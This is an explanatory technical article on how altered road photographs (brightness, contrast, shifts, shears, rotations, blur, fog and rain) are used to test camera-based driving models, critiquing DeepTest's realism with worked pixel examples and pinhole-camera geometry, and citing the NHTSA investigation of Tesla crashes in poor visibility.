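# Synthetic image transformations as tests for vision-based driving models, and how realistic they are

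## Why photographs are altered to test driving models

A vision-based driving model is a neural network that takes images from a car's cameras and outputs a steering angle, a planned path, or labels for what is in the scene. Engineers train the model on recorded drives, then need to know how it will behave on roads and in weather that the recordings don't cover. One common test starts with an ordinary road photograph, called the seed image. A program applies a transformation, which is a rule with set parameters that brightens, blurs or tilts the photograph, or adds fog to it. The engineers then run the model on the altered image and check whether its output is still correct.

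### What driving models output

The simplest driving models predict steering from a single camera. In 2016 the chipmaker NVIDIA described a network, trained on recordings of human drivers, that turned frames from a front camera into steering commands. The same year Udacity, an online school, ran an open competition to predict steering angles from road video. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three of the top entries, named Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. Epoch passes each frame through one convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across the image. Rambo merges three such networks and works on the differences between consecutive frames. Chauffeur condenses each frame into a list of features and feeds the features of the last 100 frames into a second network that retains information from earlier frames. All three output only a steering angle and do not control braking or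 acceleration.

Larger systems have traditionally split the work into perception, prediction, planning and control. The perception part outputs labels, which may be boxes around cars and pedestrians or a class for every pixel, such as road, pavement or person (semantic segmentation). According to *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026), the weakness of this design is that errors accumulate as each part passes its results to the next. End-to-end planners avoid these handovers by training one network to go from sensor data to a driving action. The action is often a planned path, which is a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds. A separate controller turns that path into steering and braking.

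The newest kind of driving model adds language. A vision-language model gives text answers to questions about road images, and a vision-language-action model also outputs a motion for the car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters, is mainly designed to reason about a scene and predict a trajectory, but it can also answer written questions.

How a tester can score a model depends on the type of output. A tester can compare a steering angle with the angle a human driver chose, and a segmentation with a hand-drawn map of the scene. Text is harder to score. Mammen and colleagues required an exact match on multiple-choice questions, used GPT-4 to judge free-form answers, and on one set of spatial questions accepted a distance within 25% of the true value and a heading within 10 degrees.

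### Crashes in poor visibility

A US federal investigation shows why it matters how these models behave outside clear weather. On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites as grounds four crashes in which a Tesla with the system engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

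On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which cites Reuters. The count had risen to nine crashes. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, and the system now relies on cameras alone. Tesla added software meant to recognise when poor visibility has degraded the cameras' performance. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, that software did not detect the problem or alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's files contained records of further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

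Tesla responded that it has improved the software. By its analysis, an update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA did not yet know which cars had the update when it upgraded the case. In its opening document for the new stage, NHTSA extended the case to about 3.2 million vehicles and added six recent incidents for analysis.

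NHTSA has since asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, along with the visibility range or fog density for each figure. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation". Tesla's reply was due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it until 23 September to complete its answers to eight of the questions. News coverage up to early December 2026 reports neither a recall nor a closure of the case.

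This does not show that tests on altered photographs would have caught the fault. The alleged defect is that the system fails to recognise its own impairment and warn the driver, which is different from predicting a wrong steering angle or mislabelling a pixel. But a developer would still want to know how a camera-based model behaves in glare and fog before customers drive in those conditions.

### Why real test photographs are hard to get

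It is hard to test a driving model by driving in every condition and recording what happens. Testers cannot schedule dense fog, and the worst weather is also the most dangerous to collect data in. There are also many combinations of conditions to cover. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of light and ten kinds of road make 200, before counting traffic. Tian and colleagues' main reason for seeking another method was that the cost of collecting test data by hand becomes prohibitive as the number of conditions grows.

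Even a team that photographs a foggy junction has no photograph of the same junction at the same moment without the fog. If the model steers badly on the foggy photograph, the team cannot tell whether the fog caused the error or the model would have got that junction wrong in clear weather too. Going back on a clear day helps only in part, because the parked cars, the pedestrians and the position of the sun will have changed.

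Labelling photographs can also take a lot of work. The car can log steering labels automatically while a human drives, but scene labelling requires a person to outline every object in the picture. The team behind Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street photographs, reported spending more than an hour and a half per image on drawing and checking the outlines. Fog and darkness make the job harder still, because the annotator must mark the edges of objects that are barely visible.

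### Reusing the label of the seed image

Altering a photograph avoids all of these difficulties. The tester applies a transformation to a seed image that already has a label, runs the model on the result, and reuses the label for the altered image. For example, if a driver held the wheel straight on a clear road, the right steering angle for that road with artificial fog over it is presumably still straight ahead.

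This makes new tests very easy to produce. Tian and colleagues produced 70,000 new images from 1,000 road images by applying seven transformations at ten settings each. Mammen and colleagues made four altered versions of every clean input, which added 12,668 question-and-answer items to the original 3,167 in their evaluation without anyone having to write new answers.

Altering a photograph also gives the tester a matching image for comparison. The seed image and the altered image show the same road and traffic at the same instant, and differ only in what the transformation changed. If the model steers correctly on the first and wrongly on the second, the alteration caused the error. A tester cannot identify the cause as directly from a real photograph taken in fog if there is no clear-weather image of the same scene.

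The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the label is still correct after the alteration. Light fog does not change the road's direction, but a photograph rotated by 30 degrees shows a road running in a new direction, and Tian and colleagues accept that the correct steering angle for such an image is hard to define automatically. The second is that the altered image resembles what a camera would record in the real condition. A model may fail on an artificial fog image because fog is difficult or because the image looks unlike any real road scene, and the test result is the same in both cases.

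### Two measures and three datasets

Most of the evidence on these assumptions comes in one of two units. For steering the usual measure is the mean squared error, or MSE. For n images, with correct angle aᵢ and predicted angle pᵢ for image i,

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − pᵢ)²

Squaring the differences keeps errors to the left and right from cancelling, and makes one large error count for more than several small ones. In the Udacity data the steering angle runs up to 25 degrees either way, and Tian and colleagues divided it by 25, which puts every angle between −1 and 1. A model that is wrong by 2.5 degrees on every image has an error of 0.1 each time and an MSE of 0.01. A model that is perfect on 99 images and wrong by 25 degrees on the hundredth has the same MSE, although it would be very different to ride in. On unaltered images Tian and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for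 Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch, so the models do not reproduce the human driver's angle exactly even on these.

For scene labelling the usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU. For a given class, say "car", it divides the number of pixels that both the model and the annotator marked as car by the number that at least one of them marked as car:

IoU = |predicted ∩ true| / |predicted ∪ true|

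IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 1,000 pixels as car, 800 of them correctly, the union is 1,200 pixels and the IoU is 800/1,200, or about 0.67. The mean over all classes, mIoU, gives a thin class such as poles the same weight as the road surface, which fills much of the picture. A model can therefore label most pixels correctly and still have a poor mIoU.

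The Udacity and Cityscapes datasets recur in this research. Researchers use the Udacity data, which pair video frames from a car's front camera with the steering angle at that moment, to test steering models. Cityscapes, from 2016, contains 5,000 finely labelled photographs of city scenes, taken in daytime and clear weather in 50 cities, mostly in Germany. Models are scored on 19 classes. Researchers often use Cityscapes both to train segmentation models and as a source of seed images.

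ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, contains 4,006 labelled photographs taken in real adverse conditions, about a thousand each for fog, rain, snow and night. Researchers in Zurich released it in 2021. It uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so a model trained on one can be scored on the other without changing the labels. Each photograph is paired with another of roughly the same place in normal conditions. This is about as close as real data get to showing the same scene in both conditions, although the traffic in the two pictures differs.

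### DeepTest and its claim to realism

DeepTest, a tool that Tian and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in 2018, did the most to set the pattern for testing driving models. It uses nine image transformations in three groups: linear (changes of brightness and contrast), affine (shifting, scaling, horizontal shearing and rotation), and convolutional (blurring, fog and rain). Tian and colleagues call the transformations realistic and say that they mimic real phenomena such as lens distortion, the movement of objects and different kinds of weather. On that basis, they counted thousands of wrong steering angles as errors that could lead to crashes.

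This is a strong claim, because such a transformation changes only the pixels of a finished photograph, whereas a lens, a moving car or fog affects the light before the camera records it. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their rain and fog images may not be exactly reproducible in reality, where the position of the sun and the size and angle of the raindrops also matter. They expect better image processing to narrow the gap. They do not give a similar caution about lens distortion or moving objects.

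Their list is also incomplete, as they acknowledge, and includes only one of the three conditions that NHTSA named when it opened the Tesla case, fog. Eight years after the DeepTest conference paper, Mammen and colleagues included glare, along with fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens, and treated each as representative of a wider category of real problems. The effects were uneven. On questions about objects in street scenes, artificial glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose vision-language model, from 42.1% to 29.5%, while fog cut it only to 40.6%. On questions from French driving-theory tests, the same model did slightly better with glare than without.

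Taken literally, those figures mean that glare is much more dangerous than fog for this model, at least on one kind of question. How far that would hold on a real road depends on how closely the simulated effects match real glare and fog. The experiment simulates glare by adding a soft bright spot at a random place in the photograph, and fog by blending a patchy white haze over it. The results for DeepTest's nine transformations likewise depend on how realistic each one is.

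## The three families of transformation: linear, affine and convolutional

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image each pixel has one value, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and in a colour image it has three, for red, green and blue. Each of DeepTest's nine transformations is a rule for computing a new grid from the old one. Tian and colleagues sort these rules into three families, and a tiny image is enough to show how each family works. This patch is three pixels high and five wide, and shows a white lane line on dark asphalt:

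```
 60   60  200   60   60
 60   60  200   60   60
 60   60  200   60   60
```

### Linear transformations change pixel values

To brighten an image, DeepTest adds a constant β to every pixel. To change the contrast, it multiplies every pixel by a constant α. Huamán, in *Changing the contrast and brightness of an image!*, a tutorial for the OpenCV software library that DeepTest uses, combines the two in one formula, where f is the seed image and g the altered image:

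g(x, y) = α × f(x, y) + β

With α = 1 and β = 50, each row of the patch becomes 110, 110, 250, 110, 110. The line is still 140 brighter than the road. With β = 100, the line would reach 300, but the image format cannot store values above 255, so OpenCV clips it to 255. Each row is then 160, 160, 255, 160, 160, and the line is only 95 brighter than the road.

Because of clipping, a large α can reduce contrast. With α = 1.2, the road becomes 72 and the line 240, so the gap widens to 168. With α = 3.0, the road becomes 180 and the line clips at 255, so the gap is only 75, about half what it was in the seed image. On this patch, any α above about 1.9 makes the lane line stand out less than in the seed image. Clipping also destroys information. With β = 100, a white lorry with a value of 170 and a sky with a value of 240 both become pure white (255), and subtracting 100 does not restore the difference.

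DeepTest's β runs from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, and its α from 1.2 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2, so these settings never darken the image. The ranges are close to those in Huamán's example program, where α runs from 1.0 to 3.0 and β from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues cite no measurements of real light to support their ranges, which may reflect convention more than road conditions. Their tool also has a search mode, which tries transformations at random and keeps the images that activate new parts of the network. In the released code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, the search script for Chauffeur draws β from −21 to 20 and α from 0.1 to 1.9, so this mode can darken images.

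The same script suggests that clipping matters more than brightness itself, at least for Chauffeur. Before Chauffeur predicts an angle, the script spreads the frame's brightness values over the full range (histogram equalisation). The result depends on the order of the pixels from dark to light, and adding a constant doesn't change that order unless clipping makes different pixels equal. Tian and colleagues reported 97 steering errors by Chauffeur on brightened images, more than on all its other single transformations combined, and clipping probably caused most of them.

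Gao and Han (2019), in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria*, use the same formula but reject any image with values outside the range 0 to 255, on the grounds that such an image cannot exist. This avoids clipping, but real camera sensors also saturate in strong light, so a tester who discards these images also discards a real condition.

### Affine transformations move pixels

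An affine transformation moves pixels to new positions and, apart from some blending, leaves their values alone. Straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel, but lengths and angles can change. If x counts pixels to the right and y counts pixels down from the top-left corner, the pixel at (x, y) moves to (x′, y′), where

x′ = ax + by + c

y′ = dx + ey + f

Huamán, in *Affine Transformations*, arranges the six constants in a matrix with two rows and three columns, which multiplies the column of numbers (x, y, 1). The first two columns of the matrix stretch, slant or turn the picture, and the last column shifts it. DeepTest has four kinds:

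| Transformation | Matrix, row by row | New position of (x, y) | DeepTest's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | [1, 0, tx], [0, 1, ty] | (x + tx, y + ty) | 10 to 100 pixels on both axes, in steps of 10 |
| Scaling | [sx, 0, 0], [0, sy, 0] | (sx·x, sy·y) | 1.5 to 6 on both axes, in steps of 0.5 |
| Shear | [1, sx, 0], [sy, 1, 0] | (x + sx·y, y + sy·x) | sx from −1.0 to −0.1 in steps of 0.1, with sy = 0 |
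| Rotation by angle q | [cos q, −sin q, 0], [sin q, cos q, 0] | (x cos q − y sin q, x sin q + y cos q) | 3 to 30 degrees, in steps of 3 |

A shear with sx = −1 leaves the top row of the patch in place (y = 0), moves the middle row one pixel to the left and the bottom row two:

```
 60   60  200   60   60
 60  200   60   60    0
200   60   60    0    0
```

The vertical lane line now slants at 45 degrees. The zeros mark positions that have no corresponding pixel in the seed image, which OpenCV fills with black by default. In a 640×480 frame, the same shear leaves a black triangle over more than a third of the picture.

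According to OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations*, the program works backwards: for each pixel of the new image, it computes the corresponding position in the seed image and copies the value there. If it instead moved each old pixel to its new place, doubling the size of an image would leave most of the new pixels empty. The source position often falls between pixels, in which case the program blends the nearest ones. With sx = −0.5, the middle row of the patch becomes 60, 130, 130, 60, 30. The lane line is now two pixels wide and stands out half as much, so even a purely geometric change blurs the picture slightly.

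Tian and colleagues instead describe applying an affine transformation as computing the "dot product of I and M", where I is the image and M is the matrix. This product is undefined for an ordinary photograph, because the number of columns in I must equal the number of rows in M. A 480 × 640 image has 640 columns, while M has two rows. Gao and Han repeat the description. The error is only in the wording, since the released code passes the matrix to OpenCV, which applies it to the coordinates.

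The code also differs from the printed matrices in two ways that affect the images. One is the point of rotation. The printed matrix rotates the image about its top-left corner, while the code rotates it about the centre by adding a shift in the last column to keep the centre fixed.

The code scales an image by enlarging the whole frame to new dimensions, without using a matrix. In the search script, Chauffeur's input step then resizes every frame to 320 by 240 pixels. This cancels the enlargement, so scaling hardly tested Chauffeur. The results fit this. Scaling activated a median of one additional neuron in Chauffeur's convolutional network, while rotation activated 199, and Tian and colleagues reported no steering errors by Chauffeur on scaled images. Epoch's input step cuts off the top 200 rows of the frame, whatever its size. On an enlarged frame those rows cover less of the scene, so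 Epoch receives more of the upper part of the picture than usual, and it made ten errors.

### Convolutional transformations mix neighbouring pixels

A convolution computes each new pixel from the old pixel and its neighbours. A small grid of weights, the kernel, determines how much each neighbour counts. OpenCV's *Smoothing Images* gives the formula as

g(i, j) = Σ f(i + k, j + l) × h(k, l)

where h is the kernel and the sum runs over all its cells. The simplest blur uses a kernel of 3 by 3 cells, each with a weight of 1/9, so every new pixel is the average of nine old ones. On the lane line, the kernel covers six pixels of 60 and three of 200, and the average is 960/9, or about 107. One pixel to the left or right it covers the same mixture. Each row of the patch becomes 60, 107, 107, 107, 60. The line is three times as wide, and its gap from the road has dropped from 140 to 47. A Gaussian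 kernel gives the centre more weight. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ from left to right, the row becomes 60, 95, 130, 95, 60.

DeepTest blurs images at ten settings. Four use averaging filters with kernels from 3×3 to 6×6, and three use Gaussian filters with kernels of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7. Two use median filters with windows 3 and 5 pixels wide, and one uses a bilateral filter with a diameter of 9 pixels.

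The median and bilateral filters are not convolutions. The median filter, as OpenCV defines it, replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. On the lane line, the nine sorted values are six 60s and three 200s. Their median is 60, so the line vanishes. No kernel of fixed weights can reproduce the median filter in general. On a black background, a 3×3 median filter leaves a line three pixels wide intact but erases each of the three one-pixel lines that add up to it. The convolution of a sum equals the sum of the convolutions, so a convolution that erased each thin line would also erase the wide one.

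The bilateral filter does use weights, but they depend on how similar the pixels are. At DeepTest's setting, a grey neighbour whose value differs by 140 counts only about 17% as much as one of equal value at the same distance, which keeps strong edges fairly sharp. OpenCV's *Smoothing Images* also introduces all four filters as linear, so the confusion is common. It matters for testing because poor focus softens edges, so a filter that preserves them imitates it poorly.

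Tian and colleagues count fog and rain as convolutional too, though they made both by combining several Adobe Photoshop filters. For rain they cite Envato Tuts+'s *Add Dramatic Rain to a Photo in Photoshop*, but don't say which of its steps they followed. The tutorial's method is to fill a black layer with random noise, smear the noise into slanted streaks with a motion blur, raise the contrast, and lay the result over the photograph in Screen mode. These steps are repeated with other grain sizes and angles, and cloud-shaped masks then thin the rain in places. The motion blur is a convolution, but it is applied to the noise, not the photograph.

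The step that combines the streaks with the photograph changes only pixel values. If a pixel has value a in the photograph and b in the rain layer, Screen produces

a + b − ab/255 = (1 − b/255) × a + b

This is the brightness and contrast formula again, but with α and β varying from pixel to pixel. Under a streak of value 100, α is about 0.61 and β is 100, so asphalt goes from 60 to 136 and the lane line from 200 to 222. For fog, Tian and colleagues cite TechRadar's tutorial *How to create mist*, which begins by cooling the colours and adjusting their saturation. These steps also don't require neighbouring pixels.

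### What "linear" means in mathematics

In Tian and colleagues' scheme, "linear" transformations change pixel values, "affine" ones change pixel positions, and "convolutional" ones combine neighbouring pixels. The terms overlap, however, and mathematicians use "linear" in a way that nearly reverses the scheme.

An operation T on images is linear if T(f + g) = T(f) + T(g) for any two images, and if multiplying the image by a number multiplies the result by the same number. Multiplying pixel values by α is linear as long as no values are clipped. Adding β is not linear. With β = 100, a pixel of 60 becomes 160, but a pixel of 120 becomes 220, which is not twice 160. A multiplication followed by a shift is called affine, so brightness is an affine change of values.

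Moving pixels, as in rotation, is linear in the strict sense because each new pixel is a copy or a fixed blend of old ones. A tester can warp two images and then add them, or add them and then warp the sum, and get the same picture. Averaging and Gaussian blur are linear for the same reason. Brightening is not linear in this sense, although DeepTest calls it linear.

When a tester combines transformations, clipping can make their order matter. Without clipping, blurring the patch and adding 100 gives the same result in either order, and the lane line ends at 207. With clipping, adding 100 first brings the line to 255, and the blur then lowers it to 192. Anyone reproducing a combined test needs to know the order of the steps as well as their settings.

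### Groupings by appearance and by cause

Later researchers have mostly grouped transformations by what the result resembles. The most influential list comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who built it to test classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. They call a transformation that degrades an image a corruption, and chose 15:

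- **Noise:** Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (as from bit errors).
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every test image. To score a classifier on one corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mean score over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps hard corruptions from dominating this mean. ResNet-50, a newer network, has an mCE of 76.7% and scores 66% on fog and 57% on brightness. On unaltered images its error rate is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, a ratio of 55%,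 so its lead over AlexNet is smaller on corrupted images.

A fixed list like this is useful for comparing models because everyone runs the same tests and nobody can pick the corruptions their own network handles best. It is less useful for estimating how often a model will fail in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average over corruptions weighted roughly by how often they occur in the real world, but the mCE gives all 15 corruptions the same weight and counts the error rate at each severity level equally. Fog therefore counts no more than elastic distortion, although it matters more on a motorway in November.

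The severity levels also have no physical unit, so level 3 fog does not correspond to a stated visibility in metres. The top level can be too strong for a fair test. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust image models' internal representations, draws on 19 corruptions (the original 15 and four extras) but omits level 5 because the damage often hides the object the model has to recognise.

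In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) compiled a longer list for driving. They searched two databases, ranked the 2,943 papers they found, and worked down the ranking until ten papers in a row added nothing new. This produced 38 transformations from 20 sources, in eight groups: noise, blur and focus, weather, distortion, affine transformations, graphic patterns (such as black patches and zigzag lines), colour and tone, and images from generative models.

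To set the intensity, they increased each effect until they could no longer make out the scene, took the level just below that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. The follow-up, *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026), reports that three people judged this limit independently. Unlike DeepTest's ranges, the scale is therefore based on what a human can still interpret, but fog and blur at the same level need not be equally common or dangerous.

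Such a catalogue helps a tester notice what a test suite leaves out, though its own list of 38 transformations omits some effects, including rain. Leonhard and colleagues later added rain as one of several moving effects, overlaying a video of falling drops on successive frames. They now divide transformations into static ones, moving ones, and ones that alter only the parts of the image the model relies on most.

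Groups based on appearance also have unclear boundaries. Hendrycks and Dietterich put brightness under weather and contrast under digital effects, although both are settings in the same formula. Lambertenghi and colleagues put both under weather. They also put JPEG compression under noise rather than digital effects, and frosted glass under weather rather than blur.

*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a tool for testing traffic-light detection, instead groups transformations by their cause, which can be the weather, the camera or the traffic light itself. This suits an engineer who starts from the conditions a car must operate in and wants tests for each.

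DeepTest's division still helps testers decide whether to reuse a label. Changing pixel values or blurring an image leaves every object in place, so a hand-drawn map of the scene still fits. An affine transformation moves the objects, so the tester has to transform the map to match. For this reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues left out all affine transformations when they tested a segmentation model.

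### Sorting transformations by the information they need

None of these groupings shows directly whether a transformation could reproduce the real effect that it imitates. A more useful way to sort them is by the information a program needs to compute one pixel of the altered image. There are four main cases, and a transformation belongs in the lowest row of this table that it requires, ignoring the slight blending when pixels move:

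| Information needed | Transformations | Real effects that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| The pixel's own value | Brightness, contrast, conversion to grey | A uniform change in exposure, roughly |
| Its position in the frame | Translation, scaling, shear, rotation, a rain or glare overlay | Lens distortion, a camera mounted at a tilt |
| Its neighbours | Averaging, Gaussian, median and bilateral filters | Poor focus, if everything in view is at a similar distance |
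| The distance to the surface it shows | Fog computed from a depth map, which records that distance for every pixel | Fog, a camera that moves sideways, focus that varies with distance |

A transformation cannot reproduce an effect in general if it lacks information the effect depends on. For example, fog makes a dark car 100 metres away much paler than one 10 metres away. If both cars have a pixel value of 60 in the clear image, a rule that uses only pixel values must give them the same new value, whatever its settings. Using the pixel's position as well helps a little, because surfaces higher in the frame are often farther away, but the rule would then make the top of a tall lorry close ahead too pale.

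A transformation needs the right information to be realistic, but that is not enough. Brightening uses only each pixel's value, as a change of exposure roughly does, but it can still brighten dark and light areas by the wrong amount. Some effects also depend on things the seed image does not contain, such as the light of a street lamp that was off when the camera took the picture. For models that use several frames, such as Chauffeur and Rambo, the effect must also change plausibly from one frame to the next.

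By this test, brightness and contrast are the least demanding of DeepTest's nine transformations. Fog is the most doubtful, because real fog depends on distance and Tian and colleagues describe no step in their Photoshop filters that takes distance into account.

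## Simulating camera movement, lens distortion and moved objects

Tian and colleagues use DeepTest's affine transformations to simulate a different camera position or angle, lens distortion, and moved objects. Geometry determines how each of these changes affects a photograph, so we can work out which ones an affine transformation can reproduce.

### The pinhole camera

The standard model treats a camera as a box with a tiny hole instead of a lens. Light from each point in the scene passes through the hole in a straight line and lands on the sensor. Let X be the distance of a point to the right of the camera, Y its distance below and Z its distance straight ahead, all in metres. If u and v count pixels to the right of and below the centre of the image, the point appears at

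u = f × X/Z

v = f × Y/Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. A longer focal length gives a narrower, more magnified view. With f = 1,000, a frame 1,920 pixels wide covers about 88 degrees from side to side, and a road sign 2 m to the right and 20 m ahead appears 100 pixels right of centre.

A photograph records the direction of each point but not its distance. For example, if one sign is twice as far away and twice as far to the right as another at the same height, both appear in the same column of the picture. When a camera turns on the spot, a program can compute the new picture because each point's new direction depends only on its old one. When the camera moves to a new place, the change in direction also depends on the missing distance.

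### Turning the camera

A camera can roll (tilt to one side), yaw (turn left or right) or pitch (tip up or down). Roll rotates each point's X and Y coordinates about the line of sight and leaves its depth, Z, unchanged, so the picture rotates by the same angle about its centre. DeepTest's code rotates the image in this way, so it reproduces camera roll exactly except at the corners, where the altered image is black and a rolled camera would record more of the scene.

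The settings are less realistic than the method. DeepTest rotates images by up to 30 degrees, but a car's body leans only a few degrees in a bend, so most of these images resemble what a loose or badly mounted camera would produce. They don't match a banked road either, because the car tilts with the road and the camera records a level road surface under a tilted horizon.

Yaw is often confused with a sideways shift of the image. Suppose the camera turns by 2 degrees. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point at the centre moves by 1,000 × tan 2°, or about 35 pixels. A point 30 degrees to the side ends up 32 degrees to the side, and moves by 1,000 × (tan 32° − tan 30°), or about 48 pixels. If the camera turns left by an angle θ, the exact rule is

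u′ = f × (u cos θ + f sin θ) / (f cos θ − u sin θ)

v′ = f × v / (f cos θ − u sin θ)

Simulating yaw requires dividing image coordinates by a quantity that varies across the image, which an affine transformation cannot do. This division also changes heights, so the parallel edges of a wall facing the camera begin to converge. A program can apply the transformation to any photograph given the focal length, without any distance measurements, so a tester who wants to simulate yaw has little reason to shift the image instead.

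Near the middle of the frame, though, a shift approximates a small turn fairly well. A point 10 degrees to the side moves 36 pixels, only one more than a point at the centre. At this focal length, DeepTest's largest shift, 100 pixels right and 100 down, resembles a camera turning about 6 degrees left and tipping up by the same amount, an unusual movement for a car.

Vertical shifts approximate pitch in the same way, as when a car brakes and its nose dips. In *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, Du, Guo and Simpson (2019) trained steering models on the Udacity data and shifted some of the images up or down to simulate driving on a slope. On a steady slope, however, the car tilts with the road, so the road ahead looks as it does on flat ground. Only the stretch beyond a change in gradient appears higher or lower in the frame.

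Du and colleagues also tested whether geometric changes to the training images help. The root mean squared error was 0.09 for a network trained on lightly altered images; 0.10 with small shifts, rotations and brightness changes; and 0.19 with heavy changes, including rotations of up to 30 degrees. An error of 0.19 is not much better than that from predicting a straight wheel every time. The heavy changes also included large shadows and stronger brightness changes, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase in error came from the geometry.

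### Moving the camera

If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 0.5 m to the right, a stationary point 10 m ahead moves 1,000 × 0.5/10 = 50 pixels to the left in the image, and one 50 m ahead moves only 10 pixels. This difference is called parallax. Shifting the whole image by 50 pixels would be correct for the nearer point but would move the farther one as if the camera had moved 2.5 m.

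The effect of forward movement on an object's size in the image also depends on distance. Driving 5 m forward doubles the size of an object that was 10 m away but enlarges one that was 50 m away by only 11%. Scaling a photograph about its centre enlarges both equally, so it simulates a change of focal length rather than forward movement.

A flat road is an exception, because there the position of a pixel gives away its distance. If the camera is h metres above the road and points horizontally, every point on the road surface has Y = h. It appears v = f × h/Z pixels below the horizon, which runs through the centre of the image. From a height of 1.5 m, a road point 150 pixels below the horizon must be 10 m away. Now move the camera D metres to the right. Each point shifts to the left by f × D/Z pixels, and because f/Z = v/h on the road surface,

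u′ = u − (D/h) × v

v′ = v

Moving a camera at height h a distance D to the right shears the image of a flat road by a factor of −D/h. The horizon stays fixed, and each row below it shifts sideways in proportion to its distance from the horizon. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, DeepTest's factors of −0.1 to −1.0 correspond to moving the camera between 0.15 and 1.5 m to the right. A car 1.8 m wide that starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane crosses the lane line after moving 0.85 m sideways, so five of the ten settings put it partly in the next lane or off the road.

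DeepTest's shear keeps the top row of the frame fixed instead of the horizon, so its images do not quite show a car that has only moved sideways. If the horizon is 240 rows down, a factor of −0.5 also moves the horizon 120 pixels to the left, roughly as if the camera had turned 7 degrees to the right. The altered image then shows the road from a car that is 0.75 m off its line and heading farther off it. Setting the top entry of the matrix's last column to +120 would keep the horizon in place and leave only the sideways movement.

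Even the corrected shear is wrong for anything that stands up from the road. If the camera moves 0.5 m, a lamp post 10 m ahead should move 50 pixels along its whole height, because all of it is about equally far away. The shear moves the base by 50 pixels but leaves the part at horizon level where it was, so the post leans at about 18 degrees. Above the horizon the error is worse, because the shear moves the post to the right when it should move to the left.

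A camera's sensor can also produce a shear. Many cameras record a picture row by row (a rolling shutter), so the bottom of the frame shows a slightly later moment than the top. If a car turns at 20 degrees per second and the camera takes 30 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows, the camera turns 0.6 degrees between the first row and the last. This shifts the last row by about 10 pixels relative to the first, a shear factor of about 0.01. DeepTest's weakest shear is ten times as strong, and a car would have to turn at about 200 degrees per second to produce it. A van that crosses 15 metres ahead at 15 metres per second is sheared by about 0.03, but the street behind it stays upright.

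### How NVIDIA shifted and rotated its training images

NVIDIA's engineers used the flat-road shear to train DAVE-2, a network that steered from a single front camera (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*). A network trained only on competent human driving gets few images from the wrong part of the lane, so it does not learn how to steer back. The engineers therefore recorded their training drives with three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras supplied real views from two off-centre positions. A program generated all the other shifted views, and all the rotated ones, from the nearest camera's image.

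The program treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a later account of the same project, explains that the shift skewed the image below the horizon and left the rest untouched. This avoids moving the sky and distant hills the wrong way, but it still distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings. The 2016 paper reports that these distortions were not a big problem for training.

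DAVE-2's engineers also changed the steering label for each shifted or rotated view to one that would bring the car back to the desired position and direction within two seconds. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 30 m in that time. To move 1 m to the left and finish pointing straight ahead, it could steer left for 15 m and then right for 15 m, on arcs with a radius of about 225 m. DAVE-2's labels are 1 divided by the turning radius in metres, so on this path the label's magnitude would change from 0 to about 0.0044. Under DeepTest's basic rule, by contrast, the steering angle should stay about the same when an affine change is small.

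The engineers drew the size of each shift and rotation at random from a bell curve with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers. The 2020 paper gives the typical spread of drivers' positions in the lane as 20 cm. If that figure also held in 2016, about 95% of the artificial shifts were smaller than 0.8 m.

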